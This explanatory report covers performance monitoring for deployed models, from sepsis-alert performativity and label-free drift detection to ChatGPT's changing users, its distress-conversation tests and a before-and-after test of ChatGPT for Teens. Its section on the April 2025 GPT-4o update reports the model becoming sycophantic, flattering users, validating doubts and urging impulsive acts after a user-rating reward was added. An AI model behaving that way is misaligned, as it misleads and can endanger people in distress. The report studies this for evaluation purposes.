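Antibiotics prevented shock in 24 patients in group A. The model was right about these patients, but their records show an alert and no shock, so an automatic check counts the alerts as false alarms. The model works equally well for both groups, but it appears to work 12 points better for group B because group B receives less treatment.

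This problem may affect the evidence on the model's second version, which Epic released in 2022 and 731 hospitals were using by August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Staff were receiving the alerts, so early treatment could have prevented sepsis in some of the other flagged patients. It probably didn't prevent many cases, because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new model arrived. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by storing the model's scores without showing them to staff. A hospital can do that before launch, but afterwards it would have to withhold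 the alerts from the people they are meant to help.

Doctors' actions can also make a model look better than it is. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects sepsis. When researchers excluded everything recorded after testing or treatment began, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

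### Monitoring patients whom doctors may treat

One simple remedy is to check only the patients who received standard care. In the example, 20 flagged patients in group A go untreated and 8 of them go into shock, which gives the correct 40%. But this works only because the doctors chose whom to treat without regard to who would fall ill. If they recognised the sickest patients and treated 38 of the 40 who would otherwise go into shock, only 2 of the 20 untreated patients would do so, giving 10%.

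*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) proves that a hospital can still use untreated patients to detect a change if either of two conditions holds. The first, conditional exchangeability, requires that among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. The hospital can also match patients on other recorded traits that influence doctors. The second, time-constant selection bias, allows doctors to pick out sicker patients for treatment as long as the resulting error stays the same size. In the example, the figure among untreated patients would be 10% instead of the true 40%. If the true figure fell to 35%, the figure among untreated patients would fall to 5%, so the hospital would measure the change correctly even though the level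 was wrong.

The hospital must also compare patients with similar predicted risks. Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, so their overall error rate is a poor measure of the model's errors on high-risk patients, who matter most. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor calibration at each level of predicted risk. Neither condition seems safe to assume for spring 2020, when doctors faced an unfamiliar disease and were probably changing how they chose whom to treat.

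Their alarm is a version of the cumulative sum chart, a method from industrial quality control. In a simplified form for alerts, let $c$ be the share that should be correct, and let $y_i$ be 1 if alert $i$ was correct and 0 if not. The chart tracks

$$C(t)=\max_{\tau\le t}\sum_{i=\tau}^{t}(c-y_i),$$

where the maximum is over possible starting points $\tau$, because nobody knows when a decline began. With $c=0.4$, each correct alert subtracts 0.6 and each false one adds 0.4, so the two balance when 40% are correct. If the share falls to 30%, the sum grows by 0.1 per alert on average until it crosses a limit and triggers an alarm. For group A, where only 16% of alerts look correct, it would grow by 0.24 per alert even though the model had not changed.

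In a second paper, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compared six designs for a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. The doctor in their example either schedules a follow-up appointment within five days or does not. The hospital can run any of three checks:

| Check | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
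| Share of correct predictions among all patients | Easy to interpret | Can miss a decline in one group |
| The same share within each named group | Can find a decline limited to a named group | Needs more data before launch and a correction for multiple tests |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group | Most sensitive to change | Harder to interpret |

The hospital can run each of the three checks on ordinary records or on data from patients it randomly assigns to follow-up, which makes six designs. The first two checks use weights to correct for missing outcomes. If one patient in five with a certain profile goes without follow-up, each such patient counts five times. The weights fail if doctors follow the model so closely that nobody with that profile goes without follow-up, which becomes more likely as the model improves. The third check, for extreme risks, doesn't need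 weights. Random assignment gives the hospital known weights and is plausible for follow-up appointments, but few doctors would accept it for antibiotics in suspected sepsis.

In simulations, the check for extreme risks consistently detected declines best among methods that accounted for treatment. Its lead tended to be larger when the decline was smaller or affected fewer patients. A simple check that ignored treatment was the fastest when the decline affected everyone, partly because treatment had already made the model look worse. In some other cases, it was among the slowest. Random assignment helped only when the change affected patients who received follow-up, because ordinary records already contained plenty of patients without follow-up.

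Feng and colleagues conclude that the check for extreme risks on ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this model. The check assumes that the records include everything relevant to the doctor's choice, which a hospital cannot verify. It can also raise an alarm because the model was badly calibrated from the start. Several outside studies found the original sepsis model poorly calibrated, so such an alarm would have been useful there, but it would not have shown that anything had changed.

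The first paper includes a test on real records from 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020. Feng and colleagues list several possible causes, including new rules for giving anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients and the effects of the virus on patients' health, but the alarm could not show which were responsible. Michigan's nurses had noticed their problem within a month, although they were reacting to the number of alerts, which can be counted without outcome data.

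### Alarms based on inputs

Hospitals can see a model's input data and scores without waiting for patients' outcomes. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals watch for changes in equipment, record systems, patients and clinical practice, and make it easy for staff to report odd results. A model can also check each patient separately. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of scoring them.

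Many changes in patients do not harm a model's accuracy, and people would soon ignore an alarm that went off for every change. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmful changes from harmless ones with a method called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M).

D3M relies on the fact that many models can fit the same training data about equally well. Suppose the training data covers adults aged 18 to 52. One model might predict that the risk of death rises steadily with age, and another that it rises sharply after 60. An increase in patients aged 40 is not a concern, because the two models agree about them. But the models disagree about patients aged 80, and the training data can't be used to tell which is right, so the model in use may well be wrong about those patients.

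The method has three steps:

1. Developers train a neural network whose last layer is a probability distribution instead of one fixed set of values. Sampling from it produces many variants of the model's predictions, and their average is the model that doctors use.
2. Before launch, developers take batches of unlabelled cases from the original population. For each batch, they calculate how often each variant disagrees with the model in use and record the highest rate. Repeating this shows how much disagreement is normal.
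3. After launch, the hospital does the same with each batch of new patients, and an alarm follows if the highest rate is unusually large by the earlier standard.

For a batch of $m$ patients, the recorded figure is

$$\phi=\max_k \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq \bar y_i\},$$

where $\bar y_i$ is the prediction of the model in use for patient $i$ and $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is that of variant $k$. The hospital needs neither outcomes nor the original training data. Because variants of the last layer alone mostly agree, Nguyen and colleagues add randomness to their predictions. The figure is therefore partly a measure of how unsure the model is.

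D3M's mathematical guarantees assume that the right answer for a given input stays the same. If the same fever and blood results start to indicate a different disease, the variants still agree because the inputs resemble earlier ones, so D3M detects nothing. Detecting such a change requires data on patients' outcomes. D3M might have raised an alarm in April 2020 because COVID-19 patients differed in other ways, but it could not have detected the change in what a fever indicated, which Finlayson and colleagues blamed for the false alerts.

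D3M can also fail when the model it monitors is poor. Many different models then fit the training data equally badly, so disagreement is already high before launch and may not rise when performance falls. Nguyen and colleagues proved that in such cases the chance of detection is about as low as the false alarm rate, however many patients the hospital checks. Epic's original model, with its pooled AUC of 0.65, could have this problem. The second version is built from decision trees, which D3M as published does not support.

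D3M distinguished the two kinds of change in experiments on one large hospital dataset, where the task was to predict death within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues first trained a model on records from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few false alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test batches. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and every rival method raised the alarm. D3M's advantage was therefore in avoiding false alarms, and the evidence for it comes from a period when the model's performance was nearly stable.

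In batches of 50 cases, D3M detected a known decline 99% of the time on images of lymph nodes. On heart disease records from different hospitals, it detected the decline 69% of the time, compared with 98% for the best competing method, and its results varied widely between runs.

### Harm to a small group

D3M would probably miss harm confined to a small group, because it averages disagreement over the whole batch. Suppose a group makes up 5% of patients, and disagreement is normally 10% for everyone. If disagreement rises to 40% within the group, the overall rate rises only to 11.5%. In a batch of 50 patients, chance alone typically moves the rate by about 4 points, so this 1.5-point rise would not look unusual to the hospital.

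The hospital could run D3M separately for each group, with a separate standard for normal disagreement. To collect 50 patients from a group with 5% of admissions, it would need about 1,000 admissions. It would also get more false alarms. With ten groups and the 10% false alarm rate that Nguyen and colleagues allowed in their benchmark tests, about one group would trigger an alarm each round even if nothing had changed.

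## ChatGPT's changing users and its answers to people in distress

OpenAI knows much less about ChatGPT's users than hospitals know about their patients, but it has estimated how those users have changed since the chatbot launched in November 2022. By July 2025, about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. A very small fraction of them write to it while they are suicidal, manic or losing touch with reality. In October 2025, OpenAI published new tests of how ChatGPT answers these users. The version in use that August failed most of the hard test conversations about delusions, psychosis and mania.

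### Who uses ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated the balance of men and women by matching the first names of a random sample of over 1.1 million users to public lists that link names to gender. It excluded names that were ambiguous, missing, or classified inconsistently across lists. In the first few months after launch, about 80% of weekly users with classifiable names had typically masculine ones. The share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The estimate provides little information about countries whose names the lists cover poorly.

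The languages that ChatGPT's users write in also changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026 more than half of active users mainly wrote in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. OpenAI classified each adult user by the language they used in the most messages. Since July 2023, weekly users had grown fastest in percentage terms in Africa and Asia and in countries with low scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Percentage growth tends to be higher in places that began with few users, so it does not show where most of the new users live.

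Users are also getting older. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that in almost every country, people over 35 sent a larger share of messages than a year earlier. In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than 10 percentage points. These figures cover only people who told OpenAI their age.

### How existing users changed

Individual users also change. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than in their first month and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample covered accounts opened from mid-October 2025, with activity up to the end of May 2026, so only accounts from the first six or seven weeks could have reached the six-month mark. The number of kinds of task is a running total that can only go up, so the rise in messages is more informative.

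The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, while total messages grew almost sixfold. To find out whether this shift came from new users or from existing users changing their habits, Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they had signed up and had a language model classify about 1.1 million messages, which no human read. Newer cohorts used ChatGPT less for work, but the share of non-work messages also rose within every cohort, and the trend among the earliest users stayed close to the overall trend. Most of the shift therefore came from existing users.

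A developer who tracked only who signed up would have missed most of this change. Chatterji and colleagues classified people's requests but did not check whether the answers were safe, so it is unknown whether the new kinds of request changed any group's error rate.

Only 1.9% of messages were classified under relationships and personal reflection. At June 2025's volume, that would still be about 50 million messages a day. The sample leaves out deleted conversations and people who had opted out of sharing messages for training, so it may undercount sensitive subjects.

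### The October 2025 tests

OpenAI released GPT-5, a new family of models for ChatGPT, on August 7, 2025. The company already had tests for self-harm, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on the models' safety tests, acknowledged that it did not yet have reliable tests for emotional dependency and some other forms of distress. One reason it gave was that such conversations appeared to be rare.

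On October 3, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, and later that month it published the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) with results from two new test sets. The emotional reliance set checks whether the model encourages unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The mental health set covers users who show signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran both sets on the updated model and on the August 15 version. Each score is the share of responses that another language model judged not to break OpenAI's policies.

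| Test set | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: user shows intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The two new sets had the lowest August scores of all 13 in the addendum. The October version did better on all but one of the 13, but its rate of wrong answers on a test of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

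Clinicians helped decide what a good answer was. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, the default before GPT-5, but they agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in only 71% to 77% of cases. Such disagreement could not plausibly produce a rise from 27.3% to 92.6%. It matters more for a difference of one or two points between later versions, which could depend on whose judgement the automated grader follows.

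### How OpenAI chooses the hard cases

Both new sets belong to OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which it introduced in 2025 because its recent models scored close to 100% on the older safety tests, leaving little room to show which version was safer. The benchmarks use multi-turn conversations in several languages that represent difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models still handled badly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), many of the conversations are very long and already contain bad answers from earlier models, so the model being tested has to depart from those answers partway through.

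The 27.3% score therefore does not mean that ChatGPT failed almost three in four people with delusions or mania in August. Suppose a model handles 980 of 1,000 such conversations well and fails in 20. It would score 29% on a test made from the 20 failures and 8 of the successes, although it succeeds 98% of the time in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

Choosing cases this way can also make the next version look better than it is. If a new version also failed in 20 of the 1,000 conversations, but a different 20, it would probably score close to 100% on the same test without being any safer overall. Related models tend to do badly on the same cases, so the effect would rarely be so extreme, but it could explain part of the rise between August and October.

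Evidence from real use is the best check on this. OpenAI estimates that in real traffic, the October version gave 65% fewer inadequate responses in difficult mental health conversations and about 80% fewer in conversations showing emotional reliance. On the test sets, failures fell by 90% and 95% respectively. The improvement looks real but smaller in use, as one would expect if the choice of test cases had favored the new version. The difference could also come from how OpenAI finds and grades conversations in real traffic.

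OpenAI published only these relative reductions. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, so outsiders cannot work out how many people still received a bad answer.

### Finding rare conversations in ordinary use

People in acute distress make up a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about 490,000 people for psychosis or mania and just over a million for each of the other two categories, with some people in more than one.

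Even if ChatGPT had given a bad answer to every message that showed signs of psychosis or mania, its overall failure rate would have risen by only 0.01 percentage points.

Automated detection is also unreliable when its target is so rare. A million messages would include about 100 with signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest. It would flag about 1,090 messages, only 8% of them real cases. A small change in the rate of false flags could look like a large change in users' mental health. OpenAI says its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. It uses the hard test sets partly because real traffic contains so few relevant conversations.

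### Why the launch tests missed it

The failure that OpenAI measured in October was already present when it released GPT-5, since the August version failed the new tests when OpenAI later ran them on it. OpenAI hadn't measured the failure earlier because it had no finished test for it. ChatGPT had been in use for almost three years by GPT-5's launch, so the company had plenty of real conversations from which to build one. In May 2025, it had acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its pre-release checks. This use of ChatGPT therefore seems to have been foreseeable.

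Changes in use probably made the failure matter more. More people were using ChatGPT, and OpenAI said in May that people were asking it for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If some of the extra messages that people send after six months make their conversations longer, users gradually move towards the kind of conversation in which the safeguards were less reliable. But OpenAI has not published several years of failure rates for people in distress, so it's unclear whether ChatGPT's error rate for them rose before August 2025.

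Data from real use still helped, because it gave OpenAI the hard cases that its earlier tests lacked. The company then added both sets to the standard tests it runs before a release.

### The sycophancy update of April 2025

Six months earlier, ChatGPT had gone wrong for a different reason. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

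About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The mix of users could hardly have changed between Wednesday and Sunday, so the model had to be the cause.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

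The tests before release gave little warning. The update did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it gave the trial results more weight than the testers' concerns.

The trial used new data from real users, as continual evaluation does, but it gave a misleading result because it measured whether people liked the answers. A person with a delusion may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that confirms it. Chatterji and colleagues found that users seemed most satisfied with conversations in the category that includes personal reflection, where good reactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one. A larger trial with the same measure would probably have made OpenAI more confident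 in the wrong decision.

This failure arose after GPT-4o's original release in May 2024, so no test at that time could have found it. It was present in the April 2025 update before OpenAI released it, and a fixed set of prompts that invited flattery could have exposed it then, without new data from users. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A model that changes this often needs the full set of launch tests for each update.

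OpenAI had such a test by August. On a fixed set of prompts chosen to provoke sycophancy, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, about 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o's 0.145 (lower is better), according to OpenAI. Early trials with real users showed a similar reduction, with sycophancy 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

### Repeating the tests on later models

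OpenAI repeated its distress tests on later releases. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, scored slightly worse than the October version on both mental health and emotional reliance. In early trials with real users, it seemed slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance. OpenAI had low confidence in both trial results because undesired answers are so rare that a small trial contains few of them. The company kept measuring after it released the model.

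OpenAI's tests and its trials with real users disagreed more clearly in August 2026. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results from a newer test in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes. The share of unacceptable messages on self-harm tripled, from 3.3% for the previous default model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in undesired answers in its trials with real users and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated conversations may have become unlike real ones, or the trials may have been too small to show the change. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI had warned of wide error bars in the GPT-5.1 trials.

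GPT-5.3 Instant, an older model, scored 81.6% on the same simulated test, so GPT-5.6 Sol was still safer than ChatGPT had been some versions earlier. These scores are comparable because OpenAI ran the current test on the older models too. Scores from successive reports cannot be compared to find a trend, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and conversations over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats this warning and reports better results for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol on all three simulated tests.

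Tests that examine one conversation at a time cannot detect some failures, because a request may look harmless unless the model also considers what the person wrote the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes temporary "safety summaries", notes on earlier conversations that ChatGPT uses when there is a serious concern. In tests that spanned several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Those tests, too, used conversations designed to be difficult.

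### Safety results by language, sex and country

OpenAI published its country-by-country data on ChatGPT use on August 6, 2026, the same day as its safety report on GPT-5.6. The safety report gives separate results for users under 18 but none by language, sex or country. OpenAI therefore publishes estimates of many groups' shares of ChatGPT users without publishing the model's error rates for those groups.

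Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, tests its models in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that 99.3% of responses to single messages suggesting a risk of suicide or self-harm were harmless, with all the languages combined. If each language had the same number of prompts, that figure could mean 99.8% in six languages and 96.3% in the seventh, where failures would be almost 20 times as common. Anthropic compared the seven languages for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found minimal differences, but that comparison covered harmful requests of all kinds, so it could have missed a difference limited to people in distress.

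Neither company's report breaks down its results on distress by language, sex or country. Anthropic publishes results from a bias test that involves age, race and gender, but the test measures how the model describes other people. In an example from its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, the question is whether a 78-year-old or a 22-year-old was forgetful, though the text doesn't give the answer. A model could pass that test and still give worse advice to older users.

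A user's country matters because a good answer to someone in crisis often includes a helpline, and helplines differ between countries and can close. Anthropic's experts found that Claude Opus 4.6 often referred people with eating disorders to a US helpline that had been disconnected since 2023. The disconnection, an example of concept drift, happened before the model's release, and the experts caught the error by reading the answers. Reviewers who know only American services could miss a disconnected helpline in an answer to someone in Kenya.

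Some evidence also suggests that a model's manner changes with the language. Anthropic published research in July 2026 on the values Claude expresses in different languages. According to *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), Claude tended to be warm and reassuring in Hindi, to challenge users' assumptions in Russian and English, and to defer to users in Arabic. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get differently framed assessments. Neither account covers people in distress, but deference and reassurance are risky when a user describes a delusion, so the finding is a good reason to test each language separately.

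Small samples make it difficult to evaluate a model's responses separately in each language. In longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without the instructions used in Anthropic's own app, and 94% of the time with them. The margin of error on the 60% was 14 percentage points, about what 50 independent conversations would give. Splitting 50 conversations among seven languages would leave about seven for each.

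A developer would need to collect hard cases separately in each language, because random samples of real traffic would contain too few of them. In a million messages, a language with 2% of use would contribute only about two with signs of psychosis or mania. Translating one set of conversations would be cheaper and allow a direct comparison between languages, but it would miss how speakers of each language describe distress.

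To estimate users' sex, OpenAI could apply the name-based method it already uses for its adoption figures. This would link a guess about a person's sex to signs of mental illness, which is more sensitive than counting who uses ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues analyzed users' jobs and education through a system that returned only totals for groups of at least 100 people. A similar rule could protect users here, although it would also suppress the results for the smallest groups.

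## Repeating the same test: ChatGPT for teenagers and an interview agent

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested how ChatGPT treats teenagers before and after a major change to the product. In July and early August 2026, its testers ran prompts from accounts registered to teenagers. They repeated the prompts after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18. The second time, ChatGPT suggested talking to a trusted adult more often but named a crisis hotline less often.

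Scores can differ between two rounds of a test because the model, the cases or the graders changed. A change in grading can be large enough to hide an improvement in the model. In a study of an AI agent that interviews job applicants, a strict new reviewer joined just as the agent was improving, and the average score hardly moved.

### What OpenAI changed for teenagers

Common Sense Media's AI testing group published the results in October. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, rather than a separate model, for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17.

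OpenAI promised "stronger built-in safety protections" in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Parents could already link their account to a teenager's and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders, reminders to take breaks, and tools that guide students through homework. Its rules for users under 18 state that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

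Users who give an age between 13 and 17 get the teenage version automatically. For everyone else, OpenAI uses a model to predict age from how long the account has existed, the hours and patterns of use, the topics of conversation and the user's stated age.

### Results before and after the launch

The Institute used more than 4,000 prompts in all. After August 18, its testers checked that their accounts had the new features and repeated earlier prompts on the same kinds of accounts. Fowler (2026) writes for the Institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the testers reran "many of" the tests, so the two rounds may not match exactly.

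ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its responses to prompts that clinicians had marked as needing a crisis resource before the launch, and in 23% after it. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. Its answers in test conversations about friendship did not improve. It refused sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised. The teenage version also largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to keep a conversation going, but it still invited users to stay in other ways, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

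The Institute also reports that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals after the launch. This figure must include referrals other than hotlines, since ChatGPT failed to name a hotline in 77% of the marked cases. ChatGPT also fell below the Institute's required score of 95% on three of five severe harms. Both results describe ChatGPT after August 18, so they do not show whether the launch made it better or worse.

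The Institute takes funding from companies that make some of the products it evaluates, and ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives money to Common Sense Media. The Institute says it keeps complete editorial independence. The funding evidently did not lead to a favourable review, since the Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. But an advocacy group also has its own reason to publicise failures, so the numbers deserve more weight than the rating.

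### Alerts to parents

An alert may depend on the state of the account as well as on what the teenager writes. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents' accounts and wrote about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no alert came. They received four alerts in their wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The Institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is.

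OpenAI responded that linking two accounts can take several hours and most of the tests may have ended before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough and that none of the test accounts produced a timely alert, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of a Reuters story.

The four alerts fit both explanations, because an account with weeks of sensitive history has also existed for weeks. Testers could distinguish between the explanations by linking new accounts, using them only for homework for a month and then writing about self-harm for the first time. An alert would show that alerts don't require a long history of sensitive conversations.

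More accounts would help too. If alerts reached parents in 20% of first disclosures, twelve accounts would produce no alert about 7% of the time, or 26% of the time if only six of them had finished linking. The tests are therefore stronger evidence against a reliable alert system than against one that works occasionally, though an occasional one would be of little use to a parent.

OpenAI's separate safety results for users under 18 measure only the model's answers. They cannot show whether an alert reaches a parent, because that also depends on the software around the model. If alerts do need weeks of history, the failure was already present at launch, and a team could have found it beforehand by running a few test accounts for several weeks.

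### Age prediction

The testers also checked whether OpenAI would recognise teenagers who had registered as adults. Over a week, they sent about 1,000 prompts that mentioned things like puberty and middle-school homework. They eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its reply, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the system deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and can take up to two weeks to decide. In the meantime, OpenAI says, users get some extra protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. A one-week test therefore shows that a 13-year-old with an adult account may spend at least a week without the full protections, but it cannot show that the system fails to identify such users.

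Age prediction also determines whom OpenAI counts as a teenager. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, published the same day as the Institute's results, describes ChatGPT for Teens as the default for accounts "identified as under 18". Any error rate for that group leaves out teenagers whom the system classifies as adults. If OpenAI improves its age prediction, the measured rate could change because the group includes different people, even if ChatGPT treats each of them as it did before.

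### What OpenAI measured in real use

OpenAI reported that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that under 2% use it for more than three hours without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The average is a poor guide to the teenagers most at risk, and 2% would be 20,000 teenagers in every million.

OpenAI also found that in conversations with a break reminder, nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes. It presented this as a sign that the reminders work, but many of these teenagers might have stopped without one. To measure the effect, OpenAI could withhold the reminder from a random sample of teenagers and compare how many stop within the same five minutes.

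OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period studied. This does not contradict the Institute's finding on crisis referrals, because the number of referrals can rise while the chance of getting one falls. Suppose that in July, 1,000 teenagers' conversations call for a hotline and ChatGPT names one in 33% of them, or 330. By September, OpenAI has identified more teenage accounts, 2,000 conversations call for a hotline, and ChatGPT names one in 23% of them, or 460, which is 39% more than in July. OpenAI may also count hotlines that appear in a panel beside the chat, whereas the Institute's figure covers those that ChatGPT named in its responses.

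### What the launch can explain

Repeating the same prompts prevents changes in the users from affecting the result. Real teenagers ask about different things in September than in July, because school has started, but the testers' prompts stayed the same. In the earlier formula, $p_t(x\mid g)$ is fixed, so a change in the score must come from the model's probability of failing on each prompt, the grading or chance. However, the test cannot detect a failure in something teenagers have only recently begun to do.

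The Institute describes the launch as "a natural experiment", but the underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds. Around the end of the first round, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.6, which had done worse than the previous default model in simulated conversations about self-harm. If the first round ran mostly on the older model and the second on GPT-5.6, the new model could account for some of the fall in hotline referrals. OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-6 Astra in September, so the second round may also have covered more than one model.

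The testers could have estimated the effect of a new model by running the same prompts on adult accounts in both rounds. Let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be the share of responses that name a hotline on teenage accounts before and after the launch, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ the same shares on adult accounts. The estimated effect of the teenage version is

$$(T_1-T_0)-(A_1-A_0).$$

Suppose the adult share had fallen from 30% to 22%. The estimate would be −10 − (−8), or −2 points, and ChatGPT for Teens would not explain most of the 10-point fall among teenage accounts. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the launch, the new model would have affected teenage and adult accounts equally. OpenAI rolled out the teenage features gradually, so for a while a better comparison was possible, between teenage accounts that had the features and those still waiting for them.

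ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time, so results can also differ between rounds by chance. With 100 marked prompts in each round, chance alone could plausibly produce a fall from 33% to 23%. A fall of that size would need about 150 marked prompts per round to meet the usual standard of statistical significance, treating the rounds as separate samples.

Whether the new settings or a new model caused the fall in crisis support matters little to a parent, but OpenAI needs to know in order to fix it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, quotes Common Sense Media's Robbie Torney, who said that on alerts, friend-like behaviour and homework the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. The before-and-after test supports this conclusion better than it supports the claim that the teenage version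 made crisis support worse, because Torney's conclusion doesn't depend on identifying a cause.

### When the graders change

Suppose two people grade an agent's work. Grader A passes 90% of cases and grader B, who is stricter, passes 70% of similar cases. Between two rounds, B takes over much of A's grading.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Share graded by A | 80% | 40% |
| Share graded by B | 20% | 60% |
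| A's pass rate | 90% | 90% |
| B's pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| **Overall pass rate** | **86%** | **78%** |

The overall rate falls by 8 points with no change in the agent. The arithmetic is the same as for composition change, with graders in place of user groups. A change in the mix of graders can also hide an improvement. If the agent had improved enough to raise each grader's pass rate by 8 points, the second round would have given 0.40 × 98% + 0.60 × 78% = 86%, the same as before.

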